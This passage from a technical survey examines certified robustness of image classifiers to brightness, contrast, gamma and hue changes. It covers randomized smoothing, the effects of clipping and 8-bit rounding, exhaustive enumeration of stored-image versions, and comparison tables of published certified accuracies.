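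The certificate covers the surrogate, but an attacker applies the real transformation. Hao and colleagues prove that if the two differ by less than a small enough $\varepsilon$, the radius for the real change is at least $R(1 - A\varepsilon)$, for some constant $A$ that doesn't depend on the classifier. They say their results include this correction and its effect is negligible, but they don't give values for $A$ or $\varepsilon$. Training makes the surrogate accurate on average over sample pictures, whereas the theorem requires a limit on the error for every setting in the range. $M^*$ has a similar problem, because they look for the maximum by interpolation and iterative search, which can miss the highest point and make the radius too large.

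So the proof covers the surrogate's error in principle, but the published certificates don't establish the numbers the proof needs. The attacks didn't contradict the certificates, since accuracy under attack was always above certified accuracy, though only narrowly for defocus blur (25.5% against 25.0%).

For a one-parameter colour change, this gap looks possible to close. The inner noise already protects against small differences between pictures. If $F_2$ stretches distances by at most a factor $L$, a surrogate error of $\varepsilon$ lowers $\Phi^{-1}$ of the vote share by at most $L\varepsilon/\sigma_2$. The label is then safe for a real change of size $\xi$ if

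$$M^*\,|\xi| + \frac{L\varepsilon}{\sigma_2} < \Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

The error $\varepsilon$ only has to be bounded for the given image, and bound propagation with input splitting can do this over a single parameter.

### A "colour" direction in a vision-language model

Vision-language models such as OpenAI's CLIP turn both pictures and sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings, scaled to length 1. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its embedding with those of sentences such as "a photo of a samosa" and picks the most similar. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, use sentences to define the change as well. Two prompts that differ only in a colour word have two embeddings, $u_a$ and $u_{a'}$, which span a plane. The method splits the picture's embedding into a part within that plane and a remainder $z_\perp$, and rotates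 only the part in the plane:

$$\gamma(\varphi) = r\,(\cos\varphi\; e_1 + \sin\varphi\; e_2) + z_\perp.$$

Here $r$ is the length of the part in the plane, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors in that plane. The lead of one label over another is $A\cos\varphi + B\sin\varphi + C$, where the constants are easy to compute. Solving for the angles where a lead is zero gives the exact intervals on which the label stays the same. In one example about shape, a picture of gyoza dumplings keeps its label for the first 77% of the way towards "triangular", and then the label changes to "samosa".

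The calculation is exact, but $\varphi$ is an angle between embeddings and has no known relation to an angle on the colour wheel. A real hue shift changes the image that enters CLIP's image encoder, which the method does not analyse, and may move the embedding out of the plane. A point on the certified path also need not be the embedding of any picture. A label certified along the whole path towards "red" could therefore still change after a hue shift of 5°.

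To check how well the text-defined path matches real changes, they compared it with a path fitted to sequences of pictures that gradually change in the intended way. For each path, they computed the share of its length on which the label stays the same. For colour, the two shares differed by an average of 6.5 to 9.6 percentage points on AI-generated sequences, depending on the collection, and by 0 to 21.3 on real photographs. Blending the first and last picture pixel by pixel gave differences of 8.4 to 12.6 points on generated sequences and 2.7 to 32.8 on real photographs. The text-defined path was usually closer, though not for colour changes in generated food pictures. The comparison on real photographs is biased towards the text-defined path, because CLIP's similarity scores helped to order those photographs.

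They also offer a version with a safety margin that allows the true embedding to lie up to a distance $\delta$ from the path. The user chooses $\delta$, and the experiments don't estimate how large it would have to be for real pictures. By their definition, it must be at least the distance between the embeddings of a picture and a matching sentence. But no label can be certified once $\delta$ reaches 1, which corresponds to a similarity of 0.5. CLIP typically scores matching pairs at only about 0.3, which puts their embeddings more than 1 apart. They sampled embeddings within $\delta$ of the path and found that certified labels almost always held, but this can't show whether real recoloured pictures fall within that distance. They warn against treating the results as guarantees for arbitrary real-world changes or for safety-critical use.

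Ordinary smoothing can instead give CLIP a guarantee over a hue angle, since it treats the classifier as a black box. Rotating the image's hue at random before it enters the image encoder gives the 77° certificate under the same conditions as for any other network.

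## Clipping and 8-bit rounding

The smoothing proofs for brightness and contrast assume no clipping, but ordinary image files can store only values between 0 and 1, rounded to one of 256 levels. A smoothing certificate can therefore be correct but apply to images that these files cannot store.

### How clipping breaks the brightness proof

The smoothing proof does not apply to clipped brightness shifts, because they are not resolvable. For example, brightening two pixels with values 0.8 and 0.5 by 0.4 gives 1.2 and 0.9, and clipping reduces the 1.2 to 1.0. Darkening the result by 0.4 then gives 0.6 and 0.5. No single brightness shift turns 0.8 into 0.6 and leaves 0.5 unchanged.

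Clipping also removes detail. An MNIST digit has strokes near 1 on a background of 0. Darkening it by 0.5 without clipping gives strokes near 0.5 on a background of −0.5, so the contrast is unchanged. With clipping, the background stays at 0 and the digit loses about half its contrast. The MNIST certificates of Li and colleagues for shifts of up to 0.5 cover only the unclipped image.

The proof holds for shifts too small to cause clipping. If a picture's values run from 0.10 to 0.85, shifts between −0.10 and 0.15 keep every value between 0 and 1. Many photographs contain both almost black and almost white pixels, so even a small shift in either direction causes clipping.

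Deterministic verifiers can avoid this problem, as Mohapatra and colleagues do by including clipping in their semantic perturbation layer. Li and colleagues left clipping out because most of the other methods did, and they point out the difference in a footnote. This difference is the only exception to their rule that every comparison uses a setting at least as hard as the earlier method's.

They also sketch an extension but did not test it. Brightening by 0.4 and clipping at 1 is the same as clipping the original at 0.6 and then adding 0.4, so the two cut-off points could become extra parameters with their own random noise. But their theorem requires different random settings to remain different after an attack, and cut-off points don't. If the attacker has already clipped the image at 0.6, random cut-offs equivalent to 0.7 and 0.8 in the original both leave it unchanged. The extension would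 need a proof that allows for such overlaps.

Li and colleagues tested one of their smoothed models on stored pictures from CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, two public test sets with fog, blur, brightness changes and other damage. At the highest brightness level, the smoothed model classified 71.8% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 82.4% for an undefended network. On ImageNet the figures were 35.8% and 56.8%. They suggest that the pictures may be too badly damaged for even people to recognize, but the undefended network's 82.4% makes that an unlikely explanation for CIFAR-10. Clipping is only one possible cause of the smoothed model's lower accuracy. The model had also learned to withstand blur, translation and contrast changes, which tends to lower accuracy, and the benchmark brightens pictures by raising the HSV value instead of adding to each channel.

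### How large the clipping error is

The classifier applies its own random shifts in memory, where pixel values can go outside the allowed range, so clipping and rounding affect only the attacker's edit, which is saved as an image. For a given shift, the resulting error is a fixed change to the picture, and its Euclidean length determines whether adding pixel noise could cover it.

Suppose a tenth of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values each lose 0.2. The length of the change is

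$$0.2 \times \sqrt{307} \approx 3.5.$$

Pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 can certify a radius of at most $0.25 \times 3.81 \approx 0.95$, even if all of 100,000 samples agree. That radius covers a decrease of 0.2 in at most 22 values, or 0.7% of the picture. Certifying a radius of 3.5 would require noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.92, almost the full range of pixel values.

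Rounding is a much smaller problem than clipping. For brightness it causes no error, because adding 10.3 levels to a whole number and rounding gives the same result as adding 10. For contrast, rounding moves each value by at most half a level. In a CIFAR-10 picture, that adds up to an $\ell_2$ distance of at most $\sqrt{3072} \times 0.5/255 \approx 0.11$.

Gamma correction can magnify a rounding error. If an attacker darkens a pixel at level 2 with an exponent of 1.33, the result is 0.4 of a level, which the file stores as 0. If the smoothed classifier then draws an exponent of 0.5, the pixel rises to about level 10 in the proof but stays at 0 in practice, because 0 raised to any positive power is 0.

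### Two-level smoothing

Fischer and colleagues devised a repair for rotation and translation, where software has to estimate values between pixels. It puts one smoothed classifier inside another:

1. Find a bound $E$ on the distance between the picture that the classifier really sees and the one that the proof assumes.
2. Build an inner classifier that takes a vote over copies with random pixel noise. If it cannot certify a radius of at least $E$, count its answer as wrong.
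3. Build an outer classifier that applies random colour changes to the picture it receives and asks the inner classifier to label each result.
4. Subtract from the winning share the probability $\rho$ that the bound or an inner certificate is wrong, and put the remainder into the usual colour formula.

The real image and the assumed one are at most $E$ apart, so the inner classifier gives them the same label. The outer vote therefore has the same result as it would without the error.

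The drawback is the number of predictions, since every outer sample needs its own inner samples. For rotations on CIFAR-10, Fischer and colleagues used 50 outer and 10,000 inner samples, or 500,000 predictions per picture, which took 24 seconds. Their error bound was 0.77, including 8-bit rounding. With their inner noise of 0.25, even 10,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only 0.81, so nearly all the votes had to agree for the radius to cover the error.

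Muravev and Petiushko applied the method to gamma correction, which never moves a value outside the scale, so only rounding matters. In their "idealized" setting, the altered picture keeps its full precision, while in their "realistic" setting, the attacker has to save it with 8 bits per colour. They estimated that, in 90% of cases, the rounding error stayed below 0.18 for exponents from 0.86 to 1.15 and below 0.22 for exponents from 0.71 to 1.33. The inner noise had a standard deviation of 0.25. The table gives their results for a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10.

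| Setting | Exponents covered | Samples (inner × outer) | Error probability $\alpha$ | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised | 0.154 to 2.44 | 1,000 (one level) | 0.1% | 81% |
| Realistic | 0.86 to 1.15 | 50 × 20 | 0.1% | 18% |
| Realistic | 0.86 to 1.15 | 50 × 40 | 1% | 33% |
| Realistic | 0.71 to 1.33 | 50 × 40 | 0.1% | 13% |
| Realistic | 0.71 to 1.33 | 50 × 40 | 1% | 20% |

Certified accuracy fell by 48 to 68 percentage points even though the ranges were much narrower. Muravev and Petiushko say this is because the base classifier now also has to withstand pixel noise and because they had to use far fewer outer samples.

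The second reason, the small samples, probably matters a great deal. With 40 outer samples and an $\alpha$ of 0.1%, a unanimous vote proves only that the share is at least 84%. Subtracting their $\rho$ of 11%, which comes mostly from the 10% of cases outside the error bound, leaves 73%. Certifying the range from 0.71 to 1.33 requires 71%, so a single dissenting outer vote rules out a certificate. Each inner vote is nearly as strict, because two dissenting votes among the 50 bring the radius below 0.22. A run with 1,000 samples at each level would show how much of the fall comes from the small samples. At the speed that Li and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, that run would take about 44 seconds per picture.

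The realistic guarantee is also weaker because the 90% is an average over pictures and random exponents. A picture with many dark pixels may exceed the bound for most exponents, so the certificate holds with the stated probability for a randomly chosen picture, but not necessarily for every picture. Computing $E$ separately for each picture would fix this.

For a clipped brightness shift, one level of sampling is enough. The clipping loss doesn't depend on the classifier's random shift, so the classifier can add a random shift and pixel noise at the same time. Li and colleagues have a condition for rotation combined with brightness and a small pixel change. Without the rotation it becomes

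$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{b}{\sigma_b}\right)^2} < \Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $r$ is the length of the clipping loss, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the pixel noise and $\sigma_b$ that of the random shift. For $b = \sigma_b = 0.4$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, 100,000 unanimous votes allow an $r$ of up to 0.92. This avoids multiplying the two sample sizes, but it covers no more clipping than two-level smoothing does.

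Both repairs require knowing the size of the loss, which is easy to compute from the original picture but harder to determine from the altered picture alone. If someone may have brightened the picture by up to 0.4, a pixel now at 1.0 could originally have been anywhere from 0.6 to 1.0.

### Counting the versions of a stored picture

Rounding complicates the smoothing proof, but it also makes a much simpler proof possible. An 8-bit image has only finitely many altered versions, and if a network gives them all the same label, that is a deterministic certificate. It requires no smoothing or knowledge of the network's internals.

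For brightness, only whole-level shifts matter, because rounding turns any other shift into one of them. A shift of −255 levels makes every picture black and a shift of 255 makes every picture white. That leaves 511 shifts, from −255 to 255. A range of 0.4 either way is 102 levels, which gives 205 versions. (Software that rounds halves to the nearest even number, as the Python library NumPy does, treats odd and even levels differently at a shift of exactly half a level. This adds up to 510 versions over the full range.)

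For contrast, let the factor $f$ rise slowly from 0. Level $k$ becomes $fk$, and the stored result changes only when $fk$ passes the halfway point between two levels:

$$f = \frac{m - \tfrac12}{k}, \qquad k, m = 1, \dots, 255.$$

There are $255 \times 255 = 65{,}025$ such factors, so a picture has at most 65,026 contrast versions, whatever its size. The real number is lower because about a fifth of the factors coincide (1.5/3 equals 0.5/1, for example) and levels that don't occur in the picture add no versions.

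Gamma changes also produce a limited number of versions of a picture. Levels 0 and 255 never change. As the exponent goes from very large to very small, each of the other 254 levels rises from 0 to 255 and passes 255 halfway points where its rounded value changes, so there are at most 64,771 versions. About 10,000 of them have exponents between 0.71 and 1.33. Running an ordinary network on each of these shows exactly whether any gamma edit to the stored file in that range changes its prediction. Two-level smoothing certified 13% to 20% of pictures over the same range, but for a smoothed network.

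Hue is harder because each pixel changes at its own angles. In each sixth of a full turn of the colour wheel, one channel moves between the pixel's smallest and largest channel values. If those values are 50 levels apart, the pixel changes six times 50, or 300, times in a full turn. If 50 is the average gap, a CIFAR-10 picture has up to about 300,000 hue versions and an ImageNet picture about 15 million. Some software stores hue in 8 bits, which makes the count small again. The image-processing library OpenCV uses steps of 2° for 8-bit pictures, so there are only 180 settings.

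Joint changes multiply the work, and the number depends on when the software rounds.

| Change to an 8-bit picture | Versions over the full range | Versions over a narrower range |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 511 | 205 (shifts up to 0.4) |
| Contrast | 65,026 | 22,000 (factors 0.6 to 1.4) |
| Gamma | 64,771 | 10,000 (exponents 0.71 to 1.33) |
| Contrast, rounding, then brightness | 33 million | 4.6 million (both ranges above) |
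| Contrast and brightness, rounded once | 640 million | 140 million (both ranges above) |

If the software rounds after each step, the two counts multiply. If it rounds only at the end, each pair of $k$ and $m$ gives a line $fk + b = m - \tfrac12$ in the plane of the two parameters, and the picture changes whenever the setting crosses one of these lines. The 65,280 lines could divide the plane into up to 2.1 billion pieces, but many lines cross at the same points, so there are about 640 million pieces for positive factors. Testing every rounded contrast version with every brightness shift would miss most of these pictures.

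Checking any single change in the table takes fewer predictions than one smoothing certificate with 100,000 samples. Li and colleagues needed 45 seconds per 100,000 predictions on ImageNet. At that speed, each picture takes a tenth of a second for brightness, about 10 seconds for contrast, and about 17 hours for the joint range with a single rounding.

### VeriVis

Pei and colleagues built a tool called VeriVis on this idea in 2017. It finds the settings that produce different pictures, applies each one, and checks the system's output. Because it needs only the outputs, it also works on commercial image-recognition services. The researchers tested it on 15 systems with 12 kinds of change, including brightness shifts of up to 100 levels and contrast factors from 0.5 to 2. On a laptop, checking one picture on VGG-19, a large ImageNet network, took 5 seconds for the 200 brightness settings and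 225 seconds for the 32,512 contrast settings.

On six ImageNet networks, the label changed at an average of 22 to 43 of the 200 brightness settings and 3,219 to 8,596 of the contrast settings. For five commercial services, including those of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, the brightness figure was 25 to 101. Each figure is an average over only ten pictures and counts failing settings, so it doesn't show how many pictures passed every setting. Pei and colleagues report that an average of 31.7% of pictures passed every setting for median blur, erosion, dilation and reflection on one network, but they give no such figure for colour changes.

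The failing brightness settings showed no obvious pattern, so testing only the two ends of a range is not enough. VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many failing settings as a gradient-based search, which follows the direction in which the network's error grows. This comparison understates how well the search works, since an attacker needs only one failing setting.

VeriVis tests contrast factors of the form $m/n$, where $m$ and $n$ are whole numbers up to 255. These factors cover every version of the image if the software drops the fractional part of each result, but they miss some versions if it rounds to the nearest level. For example, a factor of 1.002 then raises levels 250 to 254 by one and leaves the others unchanged. The nearest tested factors are 1, which changes nothing, and 255/254, which raises every level from 128 to 254.

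For combined changes, VeriVis uses every combination of their settings. Contrast and brightness together would give 6.5 million combinations, and adding VeriVis's 400 translations would give 2.6 billion.

### Whether a continuous parameter can be enumerated

Mohapatra and colleagues rule out enumeration for colour changes and rotation, because even a very fine search leaves settings in between untested. They use it for translation and for covering part of a picture, where the parameters are whole numbers. Li and colleagues make the same distinction and apply enumeration only to translation.

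The argument is correct about parameters, but a certificate concerns the pictures they produce. If the altered picture reaches the network as unrounded numbers, as when a program brightens it in memory and passes it straight on, infinitely many settings give infinitely many pictures, and only a method that covers whole intervals can certify them. If the altered picture must first pass through an 8-bit file, the same settings give at most 511 brightness versions, and checking every one gives an exact result.

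Many attacks on stored pictures are of the second kind, such as someone editing a photograph before uploading it. The check should alter the file at its full size, before any resizing for the network, and include any later compression, so that it matches what happens to the real picture. Compression with fixed settings doesn't increase the number of versions to check, because each altered picture produces one compressed picture.

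Neither view fits a change of light in front of the camera. The sensor measures the changed light and rounds it once, so the new photograph is not an edit of the old one. A stored level $k$ only shows that the original intensity was between $(k - 0.5)/255$ and $(k + 0.5)/255$, as *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?* (2026) notes in its error analysis. If two pixels had true values of 99.6 and 100.4 levels, the file would store both as 100, and multiplying the file by 1.37 would make both 137. If extra light raised the original values by the same factor, the camera would record 136 and 138, and that photograph is not among the 65,026 contrast versions of the file.

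Overexposed areas differ even more. A white sky stored as 255 turns evenly grey when an editor darkens the file, but a camera that receives less light may record clouds.

The rounding part of this gap is small enough to include in a proof. A factor of up to 1.4 raises the stored value's uncertainty to at most 0.7 of a level, and the new rounding adds up to 0.5. An allowance of 1.2 levels for every value is a Euclidean distance of 0.26 for CIFAR-10 and 1.83 for ImageNet. Pixel noise of 0.25 can cover the CIFAR-10 distance, and noise of about 0.5 can cover the ImageNet distance. A deterministic verifier can treat the same allowance as pixel noise, though noise made the problem much harder in the runway study. Sensor noise and overexposed areas need a further allowance based on measurements.

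### Tests that reveal a mismatch

1. Compute the altered picture at both ends of the certified range without clipping. If any values lie below 0 or above 1, measure the Euclidean length of the part that clipping would remove. A smoothing proof without an allowance for pixel changes does not cover that picture.
2. Brighten a picture with the software that users will have, save it, reload it and darken it by the same amount. If the result differs from the original by more than rounding can explain, brightness is not resolvable in that software. Repeating this with random pairs of settings gives a first estimate of the error bound for two-level smoothing.
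3. Attack certified pictures with saved files. The attacks by Li and colleagues used the same unclipped formula as their certificates, so the close agreement between the two says nothing about clipping. For brightness, the attack can try all 205 versions within a range of 0.4. With 1,000 votes for each version, that takes 205,000 predictions per picture, and one clear change of label refutes the certificate for that software.
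4. Replace each stored value with a random one from its rounding interval, apply the colour change and round again. *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?* uses random draws of this kind to check its own measurements. If the label changes where enumeration found none, the enumerated certificate does not extend to changes of light before the camera.
5. If the parameter range was chosen by fitting the formula to pairs of photographs, measure the Euclidean distance that remains after the best fit for each pair. If it is larger than the proof's allowance for pixel changes, the second photograph lies outside the certificate, however well the two pictures seem to match.

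## How large the certified ranges are on standard datasets

Smoothing certifies brightness shifts of up to 0.4 for 87% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 70% of ImageNet pictures. If contrast also varies by up to 40%, the figures fall to 82% and 61%. Li and colleagues published these results in 2021, and most later figures are within a few percentage points of theirs. For hue, saturation and lightness, the only published ranges are averages on small networks.

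In the table below, "under attack" is the accuracy of the certified classifier under the strongest attack tried, and "undefended" is the accuracy of an ordinary network under the same attacks. A dash means the paper does not list the figure with its results. CIFAR-100 has pictures like those in CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The number after "ResNet" is the number of layers.

| Change and range | Dataset and network | Certified | Clean | Under attack | Undefended | Samples | Guarantee |
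|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Li and colleagues** | | | | | | | |
| Brightness, ±0.5 | MNIST, 7-layer network | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 96.6% | 100,000 | Probabilistic |
| Brightness, ±0.4 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 87.0% | 87.8% | 87.2% | 42.6% | 100,000 | Probabilistic |
| Brightness, ±0.4 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 70.0% | 72.2% | 70.4% | 18.4% | 100,000 | Probabilistic |
| Brightness and contrast, ±50% | MNIST, 7-layer network | 97.6% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 93.2% | 100,000 | Probabilistic |
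| Brightness and contrast, ±40% | CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 82.4% | 86.8% | 85.8% | 9.6% | 100,000 | Probabilistic |
| Brightness and contrast, ±40% | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 61.4% | 72.2% | 68.4% | 0.0% | 100,000 | Probabilistic |
| **Hao and colleagues** | | | | | | | |
| Brightness and contrast, ±50% | MNIST, ResNet-110 | 97.7% | – | – | – | – | Probabilistic, for a surrogate |
| Brightness and contrast, ±40% | CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 82.5% | – | 85.9% | 9.6% | – | Probabilistic, for a surrogate |
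| Brightness and contrast, ±40% | CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 42.3% | – | – | – | – | Probabilistic, for a surrogate |
| **Korzh and colleagues** | | | | | | | |
| Brightness, ±0.4 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 69% | – | – | – | 1,000 | Probabilistic, estimated bounds |
| Contrast factor, 0.6 to 1.4 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 68% | – | – | – | 1,000 | Probabilistic, estimated bounds |
| Both of these together | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 62% | – | – | – | 1,000 | Probabilistic, estimated bounds |
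| Gamma, 0.5 to 1 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 66% | – | – | – | 1,000 | Probabilistic, estimated bounds |
| Gamma, 1 to 2 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 66% | – | – | – | 1,000 | Probabilistic, estimated bounds |
| Gamma, 0.8 to 1.4, with contrast, 0.6 to 2 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 62% | – | – | – | 1,000 | Probabilistic, estimated bounds |
| Brightness (range not listed) | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 86.8% / 45.6% | – | – | – | 1,000 | Probabilistic, estimated bounds |
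| Contrast (range not listed) | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 86.2% / 45.6% | – | – | – | 1,000 | Probabilistic, estimated bounds |
| Brightness and contrast (ranges not listed) | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 85.5% / 41.6% | – | – | – | 1,000 | Probabilistic, estimated bounds |
| **Mohapatra and colleagues** | | | | | | | |
| Hue; saturation; lightness | CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, small networks | Average ranges only: 58–144°; 0.31–0.46; 0.24–0.36 | 60–70% and 94–95% | Average ranges: 87–148°; 0.34–0.47; 0.26–0.40 | – | None | Deterministic, against one wrong label |

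### What the main figures consist of

Of the 500 ImageNet test pictures, 150 have no brightness certificate, but the smoothed classifier mislabels 139 of those even at their original brightness. The other 11 have no certificate because either the brightness change alters their label or the proof fails. When contrast changes too, this number rises to 54. A more accurate base network would therefore probably improve the brightness result more than a better proof would.

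On unaltered pictures, the smoothed networks are at most 2.2 percentage points less accurate than the undefended ones, which label 98.6% of MNIST, 88.6% of CIFAR-10 and 74.4% of ImageNet pictures correctly. The smoothed ImageNet classifier is provably right on 307 of 500 pictures under joint changes that let an attacker fool the undefended network on every one.

The MNIST rows are much less informative because an undefended network still classifies 96.6% of digits correctly under a brightness attack, which leaves little for a defence to improve.

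A certificate for one kind of colour change does not cover another. Li and colleagues took a smoothed model certified for brightness, contrast, blur and translation, and tested it on pictures with strongly altered saturation. It classified 63.6% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and 25.8% of the ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 79.6% and 41.6% for the undefended networks.

### Which rows can be compared

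The most reliable comparisons are between rows by Li and colleagues on the same dataset, which use the same 500 images and network design. Comparisons between papers are much less reliable, even when the range and network match, because the training, noise and number of samples differ.

Korzh and colleagues re-ran the two earlier smoothing methods themselves, which should make the comparison fairer. For brightness, their method gives the same certified radius as the one by Li and colleagues, so the two should certify the same pictures. The scores still differed, at 69% and 68% on ImageNet, 86.8% and 86.6% on CIFAR-10, and 45.6% and 43.8% on CIFAR-100. These differences are unrelated to the proof, so a lead of up to two points is no evidence of a better method.

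The leads for brightness and contrast together are only slightly larger, at 62% against 59% on ImageNet and 41.6% against 38.0% on CIFAR-100. Results for the same method can differ by this much when different laboratories measure it. Hao and colleagues report 82.5% for their own method on CIFAR-10 under this joint change, but Korzh and colleagues measured 85.5% for it. On CIFAR-100, the method by Li and colleagues scored 41.4% in one of these two papers and 38.0% in the other.

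Using only 1,000 samples also puts the older method at a disadvantage. With the noise that Korzh and colleagues used, the two lemmas by Li and colleagues require 98.6% of the votes at the hardest corner of the joint range. To be certified there, a picture can then have at most three dissenting votes in 1,000. With 100,000 samples, it could have about 1,270, which is four times the proportion.

Korzh and colleagues' largest reported lead is also their least convincing. For brightness shifts of up to 0.2 combined with translations of up to 56 pixels in each direction, they report 46% for their method and 2% for the older one. Both changes are additive, and for additive changes with normal noise, no condition based only on the vote share can improve on the older one. At the corner of the range, that condition requires 99.6% of the votes, but 1,000 unanimous votes only establish a share of at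 least about 99.3%. The 46% must therefore apply to a smaller set of changes, or the estimated bounds are too generous.

The brightness and contrast ranges in the smoothing rows are also calculated assuming no clipping, whereas the range in the deterministic row accounts for the limits on saturation and lightness. The smoothing ranges apply to a vote over many predictions rather than to an ordinary network, as in the deterministic row.

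### Turning an average range into a share of pictures

The averages in the last row give only an upper limit on certified accuracy. By Markov's inequality, the share of pictures with a range of at least $a$ is at most the average range divided by $a$. A certificate for every hue requires a range of 180° either way. On the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, where the average was 108°, at most $108/180 = 60\%$ of the pictures can have one. For the traffic-sign network trained on altered colours, the limit is 80%.

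These limits apply to one randomly chosen wrong label, so the share of pictures safe against all wrong labels must be lower. For ranges below the average, the inequality is useless because it gives a limit above 100%.

### What 500 pictures can show

Each of the 500 test pictures counts for 0.2 percentage points. If the pictures are a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals for the main results are as follows.

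| Result | Measured | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 98.2% | 97% to 99% |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 87.0% | 84% to 90% |
| ImageNet, brightness | 70.0% | 66% to 74% |
| ImageNet, brightness and contrast | 61.4% | 57% to 66% |

Scores measured on 500 images are precise enough to show that smoothing beats an undefended network on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the gaps are between 44 and 73 points. Differences of one or two points are too small to rank methods by, particularly if each paper drew its own 500 images.

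Testing two methods on the same pictures makes the comparison more precise, but how precise depends on how many pictures only one of them certifies. A lead of 3 points is 15 pictures. If one method certified 40 pictures that the other missed, and missed 25 that the other certified, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. If it certified 15 that the other missed, and missed none that the other certified, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The papers report only totals, which don't show how many pictures the methods disagree about.

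A sample of 500 images covers at most half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, usually with one image each. The results therefore can't show whether certification fails for particular kinds of object, such as nearly black or nearly white ones.

Samples this small are still common in work on smoothing. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, which concerns pixel noise, used 500 ImageNet images and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each.

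### How the noise level changes the results

Li and colleagues trained and certified classifiers at three noise levels on each dataset to measure how noise affects the tradeoff between clean and certified accuracy. The contrast columns appear to cover contrast changes without brightness changes.

| Dataset and range | Standard deviation | Brightness: clean | Brightness: certified | Contrast: clean | Contrast: certified |
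|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±50% | 0.5 | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 0.0% |
| | 0.6 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 98.4% | 98.0% |
| | 0.7 | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ±40% | 0.2 | 87.8% | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.0% |
| | 0.3 | 87.8% | 87.0% | 87.8% | 82.4% |
| | 0.4 | 86.4% | 86.2% | 86.4% | 82.4% |
| ImageNet, ±40% | 0.3 | 73.2% | 70.2% | 72.8% | 58.4% |
| | 0.4 | 72.2% | 70.0% | 71.4% | 63.6% |
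| | 0.5 | 69.4% | 67.6% | 68.6% | 65.0% |

For brightness, the smallest noise level works as well as any other on all three datasets. Even at that level, the correct label gets nearly all the votes on most images, so wider noise barely strengthens the proof and lowers accuracy.

For contrast on ImageNet, choosing the noise level involves a trade-off, so a developer who expects mostly normal pictures would choose less noise than one who expects an attacker.

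The two zeros show that too little noise can make certification impossible, even if the classifier is as accurate as before. On CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the two lemmas require more than 99.999% of the votes for a contrast factor of 0.6. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, they establish only 99.993%, so no picture can pass. The MNIST zero probably has a similar cause. Calculating the required vote share first, and checking that a unanimous vote would reach it, can avoid hours of futile certification.

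Certification can use a different noise level from training. For the joint results in the main table, Li and colleagues trained with a standard deviation of 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and certified with 0.6. On MNIST they trained with 0.6 and certified with 1.0. They found that using more noise for certification than for training raised certified accuracy for large ranges. They did not tune the noise levels or the training, so the same method could probably produce somewhat better figures.

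### Certification time

Li and colleagues certified brightness and contrast changes together on one Tesla T4, a graphics processor from 2018. Each picture took 9.8 seconds on MNIST, 45 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 326 seconds on ImageNet. This was five to ten times as long as for brightness alone, although both used 100,000 samples. At these speeds, 500 ImageNet pictures take about 6 hours for brightness and 45 hours for both changes together. The full validation set of 50,000 pictures would take 26 days for brightness and 188 days for both, which explains why the tests use so few pictures.

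Korzh and colleagues needed 2.7 seconds per ImageNet image for the joint change with their method and 3.4 seconds with the older one. Both times are short mainly because they drew 1,000 samples per image instead of 100,000. For gamma correction, their method and Muravev and Petiushko's each took about 2.9 seconds per image.

Certifying rotation takes far longer than certifying any colour change, because the proof also has to bound the errors from estimating values between pixels. Including brightness with rotation adds little time and lowers the certified share by a few percentage points. Li and colleagues certified 30.4% of ImageNet pictures for rotations of up to 30°, at 39 minutes per picture. Adding brightness shifts of up to 0.2 lowered the share to 26.8% and raised the time to 41 minutes. On CIFAR-10, adding the same shifts to the same rotation lowered the certified share from 63.6%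 to 61.4%.

### What happens past the stated range

The stated range is only the threshold used to count pictures with a large enough certified radius. Li and colleagues also counted at wider ranges. In the contrast rows below, brightness also varies by up to 40%.

| Dataset and change | Range | Certified | Under attack | Undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 40% | 87.0% | 87.2% | 42.6% |
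| | 55% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 14.0% |
| ImageNet, brightness | 40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| | 50% | 69.6% | 70.0% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 40% | 82.4% | 85.8% | 9.6% |
| | 50% | 79.2% | 85.4% | 5.6% |
| | 55% | 71.8% | 85.2% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet, contrast | 40% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| | 45% | 55.8% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| | 50% | 45.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% |

(The running text of the paper gives the ImageNet brightness figures as 70.4% and 70.0% certified. According to the detailed results, those are the accuracies under attack.)

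On ImageNet, certified accuracy falls by 16 points beyond the stated contrast range, although Li and colleagues conclude that there is no significant drop. Their conclusion holds for brightness. Accuracy under attack hardly changes with the wider contrast range, so the classifier probably still gets most of the images that lose certification right, even though the proof fails. A user who needs a contrast range of 50% should choose more noise from the start.

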